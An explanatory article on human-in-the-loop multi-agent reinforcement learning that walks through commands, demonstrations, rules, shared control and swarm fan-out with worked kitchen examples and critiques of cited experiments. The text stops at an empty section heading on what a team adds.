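# Human-in-the-loop multi-agent reinforcement learning: steering teams of agents with commands, demonstrations, policy shaping and language

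## What is human-in-the-loop multi-agent reinforcement learning?

Human-in-the-loop multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several computer-controlled agents learn by trial and error in one environment while a person guides them. The agents may be robots in a warehouse, units in a strategy game or characters in a simulated kitchen. The person may command an agent, demonstrate the task to the team, judge what the agents do, or instruct them in ordinary language.

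Human guidance can help where agents struggle to learn alone. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) observe that fully autonomous learning is often infeasible because real problems are complex, engineers find it hard to write a reward that captures what they want, and an agent that explores freely can do damage. Most methods of guidance were developed for a single agent, and much of the field's difficulty is in adapting them to teams.

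### From one learner to three

One example is a small simulated kitchen, laid out as a grid, where three agents must make a salad and deliver it through a hatch. Lettuce and tomatoes are on one side, a chopping board and plates are on the other, and a narrow corridor joins the two. At every step, each agent has five actions: move north, south, east or west, or use whatever is in front of it, which may mean picking up, putting down, chopping or delivering. The team earns points only by delivering a salad, which is worth 20.

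With only one agent in the kitchen, the standard model would be a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.95, a 20-point salad delivered after 20 steps is worth 20 × 0.95²⁰, or about 7.2 points, at the start, and one delivered after 40 steps is worth only about 2.6, so the agent does better by delivering sooner. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its probability of taking each action in each situation. Learning means changing the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

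Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this model has no room for a second learner. Any other agent can only be part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. He therefore took over the Markov game from game theory. A Markov game has

- a set of states (in the kitchen: where everyone stands, what everyone holds, what lies chopped on the board);
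- one set of actions for each agent;
- transition probabilities that depend on the current state and on one action from every agent;
- a reward function for each agent;
- a discount factor.

The joint action is the combination of actions that all agents take at one step, such as "agent 1 moves north, agent 2 chops, agent 3 moves east". Littman's experiments involved two players with directly opposed interests, whereas all three agents in the kitchen receive the same reward. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses the word "cooperative" only when all agents share a reward in this way. The team's task return is the total reward it earns on its original task, here 20 points for every salad.

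In many such problems, each agent sees only part of the room, which makes the search for good policies far larger. Suppose an agent can tell only whether the square in front of it is free or blocked. Over three steps, it can have seven observation histories: one before it has seen anything, two after the first observation and four after the second. A deterministic policy assigns one of five actions to each history, so one agent has 5⁷ = 78,125 possible policies. By Amato's counting rule, the team of three then has 5²¹ joint policies, or about 477 trillion.

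There are several ways to train a team. In independent learning, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. Centralised training with decentralised execution, the most common arrangement according to Amato, lets the training algorithm use everything a simulator can provide, including the full state and the other agents' policies, but leaves each agent with only its own observations afterwards. If communication is fast and reliable enough, a single controller can instead choose every agent's actions during both training and execution. The choice affects which agents a person's guidance can reach. During centralised training, a comment about the whole environment can inform every agent's update. During decentralised execution, guidance given to one agent reaches only that agent, unless the designers have built a communication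 channel between the agents.

### Why a team is harder to guide than one agent

Three cooks with five actions each have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 joint actions in every state. Four cooks have 625, and ten have nearly ten million. Nobody can judge that many options one by one, and a person who wants to command the whole team faces them again at every step. One remedy is to choose for the agents in turn, so that each choice takes account of the earlier ones. The number of options to consider is then the sum of the agents' actions, 15 for three cooks, instead of the product. But as Amato notes, each agent must then know what its predecessors have chosen, which requires communication or a central controller. Adding agents also does not always increase the number of joint actions. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* gives the example of designers dividing a fixed set of 1,000 control variables,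 each with *k* settings, among the agents. There are *k*¹⁰⁰⁰ joint actions however many agents share the variables.

Suppose a salad goes through the hatch and the person says "well done". One agent carried the plate, another chopped the lettuce a dozen steps earlier, and the third got in the way by standing in the corridor. Credit assignment means working out which agent's action earned a shared reward or a person's praise or blame. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Huang and Pompili, 2024) describes this problem for shared rewards, where the critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates long-term return, has to determine what each agent contributed. Praise is also ambiguous because the person may have meant one agent or all of them, and may have been reacting to something that happened several seconds earlier. If every agent treats the praise as its own, the third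 agent learns to keep standing in the corridor.

The environment also keeps changing from each agent's viewpoint because the other agents are learning too, a problem called non-stationarity. Amato describes it for independent Q-learning, in which each agent estimates the value of each of its own actions and moves that estimate towards the reward received plus the best value it expects next. The estimate averages over what the teammates did during training, so it becomes outdated when they change, and learning may never converge. Hysteretic Q-learning tries to address this by making a large correction when an outcome is better than expected and a smaller one when it is worse, since a bad outcome may be due to a teammate's exploratory mistake. When a person criticises an agent, the fault may likewise be a teammate's. A person's advice can also become outdated. Telling an agent to "wait by the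 chopping board" is sound while a teammate brings lettuce there, but bad once that teammate has learned to chop for itself.

Littman's experiments with two-player soccer on a four-by-five grid show how much a policy's performance depends on the other players. One policy, trained by ordinary Q-learning against an opponent that moved at random and then held fixed, won 99.4% of its games against that opponent, 26.1% against a hand-written opponent, and none against a challenger trained specifically to beat it. Littman attributes the last result largely to Q-learning finding policies without randomness, which a clever opponent can exploit. A teammate has no motive to exploit them, but a teammate that is learning also changes its behavior, which can affect how well a fixed policy performs.

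Even accurate values may leave a team unable to coordinate. Suppose two cooks can pass in a corridor if both keep left or both keep right, but collide if they choose differently. Each workable arrangement is a convention. Amato shows that an agent's own values can rate left and right equally, so they don't indicate which side the partner will take. Both conventions are Nash equilibria, meaning sets of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. A person might hope to move the whole team from one convention to the other by guiding a single member. Of the four difficulties, this is the only one where a person has an obvious advantage, because a single spoken rule breaks the tie. But the same rule can do harm if the team has already settled on the opposite side and only one cook hears it.

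*A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which states its problem for many agents, notes that a person can ease some of the difficulty that agents with different views of the system have in cooperating. It also cautions that the designer has to work out what feedback the person should give, where, when and how much, and has to cope with feedback that varies with mood, motivation and personal bias.

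### Where a person's input can enter

Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, sort methods by the stage of learning that advice affects. A value-based agent uses rewards to estimate values, derives a policy from those values, and uses the policy to choose an action. Advice can act on the rewards, the values, the policy or the choice of action. They define advice as signals a teacher can give without performing the task, so their definition excludes demonstrations, which supply training data. Language can also be part of a policy's input, alongside observations such as the positions of objects.

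| Kind of input | Example in the kitchen | What it changes | Before training | During training | At execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | "Agent 2, fetch a plate now" | The action: an override replaces the one that the agent's own policy would have taken | No | Sometimes, to direct exploration | Yes, its main use |
| Demonstration | A person plays one cook, or people play all three | The training data | Yes, its main use | Yes, when a person shows the right action in situations that the learners have reached | No |
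| Policy shaping | "Right" or "wrong" after agent 1 starts to chop | The action probabilities | No | Yes, its main use | Possible, if the agent keeps its record of the judgements |
| Evaluative feedback | +1 when agent 3 clears the corridor | The reward, or the values that the agent learns | Possible, on recorded runs | Yes, its main use | Only if learning continues |
| Language | "Keep the corridor clear" | An input that the policy reads, or a rule or reward that a program derives from the words | Yes, as written rules | Yes | Yes |

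Policy shaping and evaluative feedback can start from the same button press, but the algorithm uses it differently. If the algorithm treats the press as reward, it adds a human term to the environment's reward, R′ = R + Rʰ, and the effect spreads back to earlier actions through the value estimates. In policy shaping, the algorithm instead uses the press to estimate how likely each action is to be right, then multiplies the agent's own action probabilities by that estimate. Reward shaping is the general name for adding terms to the reward to make wanted behaviour easier to learn. It does not require a person, and engineers often do it with a formula.

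The timing of the input also affects how much it must contain. Najar and Chetouani use "general advice" for advice given before learning starts, which must make sense by itself, such as "if the corridor is occupied, wait". Contextual advice is given during the task, and its meaning depends partly on when it is given. They call it guidance if it concerns a future action and feedback if it concerns a past one. With one agent, the context supplies most of what the person leaves out. "Not there" is clear if only one cook is moving, but if three are moving at once, somebody or something must also determine which of them the words concern. The survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* divides a person's involvement more finely, into the development, learning, evaluation and deployment of an agent. Development comes before training, during evaluation the person inspects what the agent has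 learned, and deployment is execution.

We can also describe the entry points without looking inside the learner. Abel and colleagues place a program between the agent and its environment, and the person acts only through that program, by changing the agent's actions or the states and rewards it receives. In their example, an agent moves around a grid with lava pits. When it tries to step into a pit, the program blocks the action and returns the agent's unchanged position, with a penalty at least as bad as the lava's own reward of −200. The agent soon stops trying to enter the pits, without receiving any sign that a person was involved.

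They prove a modest guarantee for this kind of blocking. If the person's estimate of every action's value is wrong by at most β, the program can block every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state without ever blocking the best action. This is because the best action's estimate is at most β too low and any other action's is at most β too high. An action that isn't blocked is at most 4β worse than the best action, since its estimate can be up to 2β lower and the errors in the two estimates can hide another 2β. The proof concerns a single agent that sees the full state. In a team, an action's value depends on what the teammates are doing, so an estimate that was within β may no longer be once they change their behavior.

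These experiments used simulated humans instead of live people. Abel and colleagues had someone who knew the task write a program to play the human's part, because involving a real person would have taken a great deal of work and could have slowed training unacceptably. Simulated humans, whether hand-written programs or language models, make experiments easier to run and repeat. But they don't get tired or change their minds unless programmed to, so results with them may overstate how well a method would work with real people.

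### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop if the system needs their input to learn or act, and on the loop if the system runs by itself while they watch and step in when needed. For example, someone who rates every salad is in the loop if the agents can't learn without those ratings. Someone who watches three trained cook agents and presses a stop button when two of them jam the corridor is on the loop. The same person can switch between these roles.

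Authors do not keep to the distinction between humans in the loop and humans on the loop. Abel and colleagues count people who sit in self-driving cars, ready to take over in danger, as humans in the loop, although such people mostly watch. Sun and colleagues use "human-in/on-the-loop" to cover both. The difference matters for teams mainly because it changes what the person must attend to. A person in the loop must make an effort for every agent that needs input, while a person on the loop must notice which of several agents is about to go wrong.

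### Origins in simulated soccer

People advised single learning programs before they advised teams. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) built one such learner, a neural network trained by Q-learning, and let an observer give it suggestions at any time in a simple programming language.

Teams of agents entered this research through RoboCup, a robotics competition with a league for simulated soccer. The league added a contest for coaches in 2001, according to Akiyama, Dorer and Lau's *On the Progress of Soccer Simulation Leagues*. Coaches gave advice in a standard language called CLang, using rules that each had a condition and an instruction. UT Austin's *CLang* page explains that the language needed unambiguous semantics because a coach might have to work with players from another research group. The coach was an agent rather than a person, and Davin,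 Riley and Veloso's *CommLang* describes its task as advising a team it does not know. By 2005 the organisers had changed the task to identifying opponents' strategies, so the contest no longer tested advice.

*Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) describes a learning team that received human advice. Three "keepers" tried to keep the ball from two "takers" in a 20 by 20 metre square. The takers followed fixed rules, while the keepers learned from a constant reward for every time step that they kept possession. The researchers wrote four advice rules based on their first impressions of the players' weaknesses and tested them one at a time. Each rule applied to every keeper throughout training. Under "Hold Advice", for example, the keeper with the ball was advised to hold it if no opponent was within 8 metres. Whenever a rule's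 condition was true, a separate advice unit added 2.0 to the keeper's learned value for a recommended action, or subtracted 2.0 from its learned value for a discouraged one. The keeper continued to adjust its learned values, so it could in time cancel bad advice.

In five training runs with Hold Advice and five without any, the advised keepers consistently kept the ball longer, but they did not learn faster, which surprised the researchers. The human input in these runs was a handful of hand-written CLang rules, and no one spoke to the players during the game. The natural language in the paper's title refers to a separate component, a program that learned to translate English into CLang from 500 CLang rules with English translations. It got about a third of new sentences completely right and most of the others mostly right.

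The task also avoided much of what makes teams hard to guide. A keeper made decisions only when it had the ball, and the other two followed a fixed routine for receiving a pass. Because only one keeper was choosing at any moment, a rule about "the player with the ball" applied to one agent, and there was no large set of joint actions like the kitchen's 125.

Peter Stone, who co-wrote the keeper study, later worked with W. Bradley Knox on TAMER, a 2009 method for training a single agent by approval and disapproval. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. A person watches the agent and gives numerical feedback, H(s, a), on the action *a* it took in state *s*. The agent fits a function Ĥ to all the feedback so far by minimising the squared difference between the function's predictions and the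 person's feedback. In the next state, it takes the action for which Ĥ predicts the most approval, without needing any reward from the environment.

Other methods for single agents followed. Policy shaping dates from 2013, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues learned a reward function from people's choices between pairs of clips one or two seconds long. All of these methods could assume the feedback was about the one agent on the screen. For the three cooks, TAMER's function would have to predict approval for 125 joint actions in every state. If each cook has its own function instead, the designer needs a rule for deciding which function each button press should train.

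### The usual test environments

Four environments recur in experiments with teams. Overcooked, a simplified version of the video game of the same name, usually puts two cooks in a cramped kitchen where they must prepare and deliver dishes without blocking each other. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a limited number of hints, so success depends heavily on shared conventions. The multi-agent particle environment is a two-dimensional world in which discs cover landmarks, chase one another or exchange short signals. In StarCraft micromanagement, each agent controls one unit in a small battle and sees only what is near that unit. AlphaStar, a well-known StarCraft program, differs in that it controls all its units with one central agent, as Amato points out.

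## How do direct commands work, and how many agents can one person command?

A command tells one or more agents what to do next. Three common kinds differ in how long the command lasts and how much the agents still decide for themselves. With an override, the person presses "north" and the cook moves north, whatever its policy would have done. A target assignment names a goal, such as "agent 2, fetch a plate", and a program or the agent's policy chooses the individual steps. Regrouping changes which agents work together, for example by pairing two cooks at the chopping board while the third delivers.

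The kind of command determines how much the person must decide. Someone who overrides all three cooks chooses among 125 joint actions at every step. But there are only five ways to divide three cooks into groups (all together, all apart, or one of three pairs with the other cook alone), and a grouping can stay in place for many steps. The difference grows with team size. Ten cooks have 115,975 groupings and nearly ten million joint actions.

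A person can also take control of one agent after another to record training data, but that is a way of giving demonstrations.

### From an instruction to 300 steps of steering

*LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems* (Siedler and Gemp, 2025) tests commands that assign targets to agents, which a program carries out by overriding the agents' own actions. Three simulated aircraft fight a forest fire on an island. They fly at constant speed and can only steer and drop water. Each receives a small image of the ground below and eight numbers, which include its position, the position of the nearest tree and whether that tree is burning. Wind, humidity and slope affect how the fire spreads, but the aircraft cannot observe them. Siedler and Gemp changed the rewards so that putting out a burning tree earned up to 1,000 points, while wetting a living tree or collecting water earned at most 0.1.

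A command passes through these steps:

1. A controller writes an instruction. The rule-based controller fills a template with the positions of the aircraft and the fires, and tells the aircraft to go to their closest fire. The free-form controller is a language model that reads a rough description of the scene ("1 fire, top right") and writes a strategy for extinguishing all fires.
2. Another language-model component, the mediator, turns the instruction into tasks. Each task names an aircraft and a target location.
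3. A program steers the aircraft to the target, overriding the aircraft's own policy. If the aircraft is carrying water, it keeps the water on the way.
4. The aircraft's policy takes over again on arrival. If the aircraft has not arrived after 300 steps, the controller can issue a new instruction.
5. The training algorithm updates the policy that all three aircraft share, using the commanded steps as well as the others.

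The free-form controller in these experiments was a language model simulating a human, and no live person gave commands. The researchers tried two small models, Pharia-1 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

| Mediator | Commands | Episode reward | Reward for extinguishing trees | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 238.34 ± 14.34 | 1.18 ± 0.16 | 2.65 |
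| Pharia 7B | Rule-based | 437.65 ± 43.28 | 13.75 ± 1.38 | 2.96 |
| Pharia 7B | Free-form | 372.05 ± 24.45 | 5.89 ± 0.79 | 3.99 |
| Llama 8B | Rule-based | 376.18 ± 21.98 | 15.76 ± 1.76 | 3.13 |
| Llama 8B | Free-form | 331.22 ± 39.88 | 6.73 ± 0.81 | 5.72 |

Both kinds of command did better than none. Rule-based commands did better than free-form ones with both mediators and on both measures, and they earned about 2.3 times as much reward for extinguishing trees. The difference between the two kinds is least certain for Llama's episode reward, where it is 45 points with margins of 22 and 40. Siedler and Gemp write in the abstract of the March 2025 version that the free-form controller had the stronger effect, but their own table shows the opposite.

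The sample strategies in the paper's appendix suggest why the free-form commands did worse. Llama often sent aircraft to surround a fire or to wet trees in its path. A real fire crew might do the same, but these actions received almost no reward. In one sample, Pharia sent the same two aircraft to both the centre right and the bottom right, giving each as the location of the same fire. "Go to the closest fire", by contrast, matched the reward almost exactly. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well free-form commands from a firefighter, or from a stronger language model, would work.

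Teams of four, five and six aircraft given the rule-based commands also did better than uncommanded teams, though their reward for extinguishing trees fell slightly as team size grew.

### Learning from actions the policy did not choose

The aircraft learn by Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. PPO lets the current policy act for a while and then estimates, for each recorded action *a* in situation *s*, how much better things went than expected. This estimate is called the advantage, A. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to maximise the average of

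min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s).

Here π_old is the policy that collected the data, π_new is the policy being trained, and "clip" keeps ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, the value used for the aircraft, raising a good action's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value in one round of updates does not increase the objective any further.

This average is only right if the recorded actions occur about as often as π_old would choose them, and commands break that assumption. Suppose an aircraft's policy would turn left at some point with probability 5% and right with probability 95%. (Steering is really a continuous number, but two options make the example simpler.) In 100 passes, the policy alone would produce about five left turns. If a command forces a left turn every time, the data contain 100 of them, and left turns get 20 times their proper weight.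 Clipping limits the rise in the left-turn probability in one round to roughly one percentage point, from 5% to 6%, but the same bias returns in the next round.

Errors in the value estimates also do more harm. Suppose the algorithm underestimates the value of a situation by 10 points, so every action taken there looks 10 points better than it was. If the policy chooses its own actions, the error favours left and right turns alike and the effects cancel on average. But if the data contain only left turns, the policy drifts towards turning left even if turning right is just as good.

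Siedler and Gemp's pseudocode stores commanded actions with all the others and still computes ρ from the policy's own probabilities, and they describe no correction. Designers could divide by the action's probability under the command, which is 1 here, but each commanded turn would then count for only a twentieth as much. They can also leave commanded steps out of the policy update, but then the agents lose whatever they could have learned from the commands. Other options are to use Q-learning, which can learn from actions that the agent did not choose, or to treat the commands as demonstrations and train the policy to imitate them.

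If the commands are good, the bias may even help by pushing the policy towards the commanded actions. But it is hard to tell how much the aircraft learned. According to the appendix, each command typically controls an aircraft for about 200 of every 300 steps, while according to the paper's discussion, aircraft fly independently for only about 10 steps. Much of the reward in the table may therefore come from the program that steered the aircraft. A test with the commands switched off after training would show what the policy had learned, but Siedler and Gemp do not report one. They also conclude that early commands help most, although none of their experiments compares early commands with late ones.

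### Rules written in advance

A person can also write rules before training and have a program enforce them, as Abel and colleagues did to keep an agent out of lava. Chung, Luo and colleagues (2020) extended this idea to several learners in *Battlesnake Challenge*. In their game, snakes move around a grid, eat food to stay alive and try to outlast one another. The snakes are opponents, so the experiments show how rules affect separate learners in a shared environment, but not how they affect a team.

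The researchers wrote four rules: avoid walls, never reverse into your own body, look for food when hungry, and try to kill other snakes. They compared three ways of applying such rules:

- Action masking sets the probability of a forbidden move to zero during training, before the snake picks its move. The snake still draws its moves from its own policy, in its masked form, so PPO's assumption holds.
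- Action overwriting leaves training alone and replaces forbidden moves once the snake is competing.
- Reward manipulation, a form of reward shaping, changes the points instead, for example by subtracting 0.4 when a snake hits a wall.

With five snakes on an 11 by 11 board, masking made the snakes survive longer. After 10 million training steps, the longest episodes lasted a little over 250 turns without any rule, about 300 when masking enforced the rule against hitting walls, and more than 350 when it enforced the rule against reversing.

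The researchers then entered four snakes in an online arena to compare ways of applying the rule against reversing. In 30 games with all four snakes, the last survivor scored four points and the first to die scored one. Each pair also played ten games against each other.

| How the rule was applied | Mean score, four-snake games | Deaths from reversing | Wins in 30 one-on-one games |
|---|---|---|---|
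| No rule | 2.20 | 26.6% | 13 |
| Action masking | 2.53 | 0% | 9 |
| Reward manipulation | 2.90 | 13.3% | 17 |
| Action overwriting | 2.33 | 0% | 21 |

In the one-on-one contest, the masked snake won the fewest games and the snake with overwriting won the most, including nine of its ten games against the snake trained with reward manipulation. These results conflict with Chung and colleagues' description of the two contests as consistent, with the snake that had no rule doing worst. They entered only one randomly chosen policy for each method, so the differences may be due to those particular snakes. Masking and overwriting did eliminate deaths from reversing. An enforced rule can guarantee that an agent avoids one mistake without making it better at the rest of the task.

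### Agents that ask to be regrouped

A system can send commands only when the agents need them, rather than on a schedule. *HARP* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach in StarCraft II battles. Its agents train without human input and request help only after deployment.

During training, the system learns how to divide the agents into groups. It gives each agent a weight for its contribution to the group's estimated value, and moves agents whose weight is below the group's average to another group. After training, it decides when to ask for help by measuring how much the value estimates differ:

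Var = α × (variation among agents within each group) + β × (variation between groups).

The coefficients α and β weight each part. If the result is higher than every value in a recent history of ten, the system asks a person for help. The result measures disagreement between estimates, so it does not directly show that the agents are about to make a mistake, and agents that are equally confident can still all be wrong.

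The person sees the units' relative positions and health, and proposes new groups. A second learned component, the group critic, estimates the value of the proposal. It treats each agent as a point in a graph, with links only between members of the same group, so its estimate does not depend on the order the agents are listed in. The system accepts the proposal if its estimated value is higher than that of the current grouping. Otherwise the person can try again, and may learn from the rejection.

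The researchers tested HARP on six battle maps. These are its win rates with and without human help:

| Map | Without human help | With human help |
|---|---|---|
| 8 marines against 8 | 96.0% | 100% |
| 10 mixed units against 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 marines against 6 | 65.6% | 100% |
| 8 marines against 9 | 90.6% | 100% |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 93.7% | 100% |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 93.7% | 100% |

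People intervened in fewer than a quarter of steps on every map. The share was 2.61% on the easiest map and around 20% on the two maps where the marines were outnumbered by one. Hu and colleagues describe their helpers as non-experts but do not say how many took part or how long they took to answer.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from regrouping. In the algorithm, the person supplies new actions along with the new groups, and the game carries out those actions. At other times, each agent picks the action it estimates to have the highest value, and the algorithm does not show the new grouping changing those estimates. On the map with five marines against six, people typically moved healthy units forward and pulled damaged ones back, which is a sound tactic for individual units however they are grouped. Direct control for a fifth of the steps may therefore account for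 much of the rise from 65.6% to 100%.

The critic is also limited by its training, in which it learns to reproduce the values of the groupings that the system found. On the maps where the marines were outnumbered by one, the system had put every unit in a single group, so the critic may have been trained on few of the groupings that people proposed. The researchers did not test human help with the critic switched off, which would have shown whether its checks improved the results.

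### Blending a person's intention with the robots' own

An override replaces the agent's own choice for as long as it lasts. In shared control, the system combines the person's input with the agent's choice. *HI-GVF* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies shared control to three robots that put out fires. The person draws a path for one robot, and the robots pass the person's intention on to one another.

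Each robot repeatedly adjusts its intended direction of movement towards its own target, usually the largest fire it can see, and towards its neighbours' intended directions. The person's path also influences the direction of the robot they have selected. Fixed weights determine how strong each influence is. A separate rule keeps the robots in formation, and a final check changes their speed and direction only as much as needed to prevent collisions.

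In a simulation with five growing fires, robots working alone lost an area of 51,547 units. When a person redirected them from a visible fire to a more dangerous one behind an obstacle, they lost 48,254 units, 6% less than when working alone, although the postponed fire burned a larger area. When a person instead led them to a fire they had not detected, they lost 49,310 units, 4% less than when working alone. These figures come from one layout, in which the person could see something that the robots could not.

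The researchers also ran physical robots with a live operator, who chose a robot through a brain-computer interface, drew its path with eye movements and paused the team with a hand gesture. After the robots eliminated one target on their own, the operator guided them to a more dangerous target hidden behind a barrier before they went on to the one they could see. The robots used hand-designed controllers, so the experiment does not show how a team with learned policies would respond to the same blending.

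### Corrections that last

A command may also need to stay in force. If a cook's knife breaks, "agent 1, stop chopping" should apply until someone replaces the knife. This is a problem for teams directed by a language model, because the model repeatedly replans from a growing record of events, and an instruction from ten minutes ago may have little influence on the next plan.

In *Structured Authority Injection*, Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that operators enter corrections in a fixed format instead of free text. A correction can be a constraint, which rules something out ("Robot 2's battery is critical; give it no more jobs"), a priority, which makes a task more urgent, or a strategy, which sets a way of working, such as keeping the robots in separate areas. Constraints take precedence over priorities, and priorities over strategies. A program rejects incomplete entries and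 puts the valid ones at the start of every prompt to the planner. Each correction has its own expiry rule, and the planner cannot edit or delete corrections.

The researchers tested nine language models in eight simulated scenarios, running each combination five times. Of the 71 comparisons with a valid result, the corrections raised the success rate in 18, lowered it in 13 and left it unchanged in 40. In one scenario, where robots had to form two large groups one after the other, the corrections raised two models from 0% to 100% success but dropped another from 100% to 0%. A model's size did not predict whether it would benefit. Most of the nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may respond differently.

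The comparison also does not test the main claim. The planners without structured corrections received no correction at all, so the results do not show whether the fixed format works better than the same correction in plain text. The researchers entered the corrections before planning began, so no live operator had to notice a problem and respond to it. The planners were prompted language models, and the robots did not learn from the corrections.

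### The fan-out estimate

All these methods need some of a person's attention, and adding agents divides it further. Researchers who study human-robot interaction often estimate how many robots one person can manage, a number called fan-out, from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it working well again. The estimate is

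fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 15 seconds, the fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. While the first robot works alone, the person has time to attend to four others.

The fan-out given by the formula is best read as an upper limit. The formula treats all robots as alike and their needs as predictable, but if two robots get stuck at the same moment, one must wait, so the real number is lower. It also omits the time needed to switch attention, unless the interaction time includes it. If the person needs another five seconds to recall what each robot was doing, the interaction time becomes 20 seconds and the fan-out falls to four.

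Another assumption is that the robots do not affect one another, which is rarely true of a team. Sending one cook into the corridor may block the other two, who then need commands as well. A larger team can also shorten each agent's neglect time. If extra cooks crowd the kitchen and each can work alone for only 30 seconds, the fan-out drops from five to three.

Learning can help most with neglect time. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) notes that a highly autonomous robot suffers little from neglect but also gains less when a person steps in. Better policies may therefore let one person manage more agents while giving that person less influence over each. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025) warns that a complex swarm can also distract operators or make them focus too narrowly on one part of it. For example, an operator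 who watches only the corridor will not notice a cook waiting at the hatch.

### One speaker and four robots

In *Interactive Language* (Lynch, Wahid and colleagues, 2022), one person guided four real robot arms at once by speaking to them. Each arm pushed coloured blocks around a board, using a policy that took the latest instruction and the camera image as input. The policies learned by imitating recorded human control, without reinforcement learning. One policy had an estimated success rate of 93.5% over 87,000 different short instructions, such as "push the blue triangle to the top left corner".

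The researchers tested longer tasks, such as arranging blocks into a shape, with one arm at a time. When a person could speak at any moment, 85% of attempts succeeded, with an average of 15 instructions. When the person had to fix all the instructions in advance, the success rate fell to 25%, with an average of 6.5 instructions. Most of the benefit thus came from seeing and correcting mistakes, which takes up the person's attention.

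The researchers demonstrated the system with four arms but reported no success rate. We can only roughly estimate how close the speaker was to the limit. In one of their examples, a single arm took five minutes to complete an arrangement. At 15 instructions, that is one every 20 seconds. If the speaker needs five seconds to look, decide and speak, each arm can work alone for the other 15 seconds, and the fan-out is 15/5 + 1 = 4. The five seconds is a guess, and a slower speaker could manage fewer arms. Nothing in the researchers' description suggests that one arm's progress depended on another's, so the task also avoided a difficulty that teams face.

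### Commanding a swarm as a whole

Fan-out matters less if a single command can reach every robot. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), the operator draws on a touchscreen to show where robots should be concentrated, and a program on each robot computes its movements. The drawing takes the same effort for ten robots as for a hundred, but the operator doesn't control which robot goes where.

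Swarms can also perform worse when a person commands them too often. After a command, the robots need time to settle into their new arrangement, and another command during that time can leave them scattered. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". Suppose a person tells a swarm to turn east, then north five seconds later. Some robots may have finished the first turn while others have barely started, so the swarm splits. If the person waits until all the robots are moving east, they can turn north together. The fan-out formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that a robot's performance can only get worse while nobody attends to it.

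The best time for the next command depends on how far the swarm has settled. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* suggests estimating this from the time since the last command, how accurately the robots are heading in the intended direction, and how closely they stay together. The touchscreen system similarly helps the operator by plotting the swarm's progress towards the drawn pattern.

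An operator's sense of time is unreliable. *From One to Many* (2024) cites an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which people controlling a swarm became more absorbed and felt that time passed more quickly when there were more robots and they moved faster. The number of robots may also change during a mission, which is the subject of *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026). The fan-out formula has no term for such changes or for fatigue after a demanding period.

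The largest trials took place in OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that tested swarms of ground and air robots at urban training sites. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a system that its developers tried at the programme's third field experiment. The operator marks areas of interest on a tablet, and each robot moves to bring the time the swarm spends in each area closer to the pattern the operator asked for. The robots share information and continue exploring without constant supervision. The developers argued that this would reduce the operator's workload, but they had not yet run the experiment they planned to measure it. Their robots computed movements from a mathematical objective instead of using policies learned by trial and error.

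*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a larger system, which its developers tested at five sites over four years. In the sixth field experiment, they examined how to integrate more than 150 autonomous vehicles and whether one operator could command them in tactical manoeuvres. By then, operators were giving the swarm mission-level objectives instead of controlling vehicles one at a time. A swarm that is still learning would be harder to command, because the time it needs to settle after a command could change as its policies change.

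## How does a team learn from demonstrations?

A command changes what agents do at the moment a person gives it. A demonstration gives them examples to learn from, so the person doesn't have to be there afterwards. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning. People perform the task, a program records each situation *s* along with the action *a* that the person chose, and the algorithm trains a policy to choose the same action in the same situation. If the actions come from a short list, the usual loss is

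L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(a|s),

where the sum runs over the N recorded pairs. If the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.8, that pair adds 0.22 to the sum, and if it gives the action only 0.1, the pair adds 2.30. If an action is a position or a steering angle, the loss is usually the squared distance between the policy's output and the recorded action. Neither formula contains a reward, so the policy learns what the person did without learning what it was for.

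The recordings cover only the situations the demonstrators encountered. Once the policy makes a mistake, it may reach an unrecorded situation, where its next action is little better than a guess. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, extend a standard result about this problem from one agent to several. If the policy's average error in the demonstrated situations is at most ε, the return it loses over H steps can grow in proportion to εH². For example, a policy with a 1% error rate makes about one mistake in a 100-step run. On average, the mistake comes halfway through, so it spoils about 50 steps if the policy never recovers.

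### What a team adds

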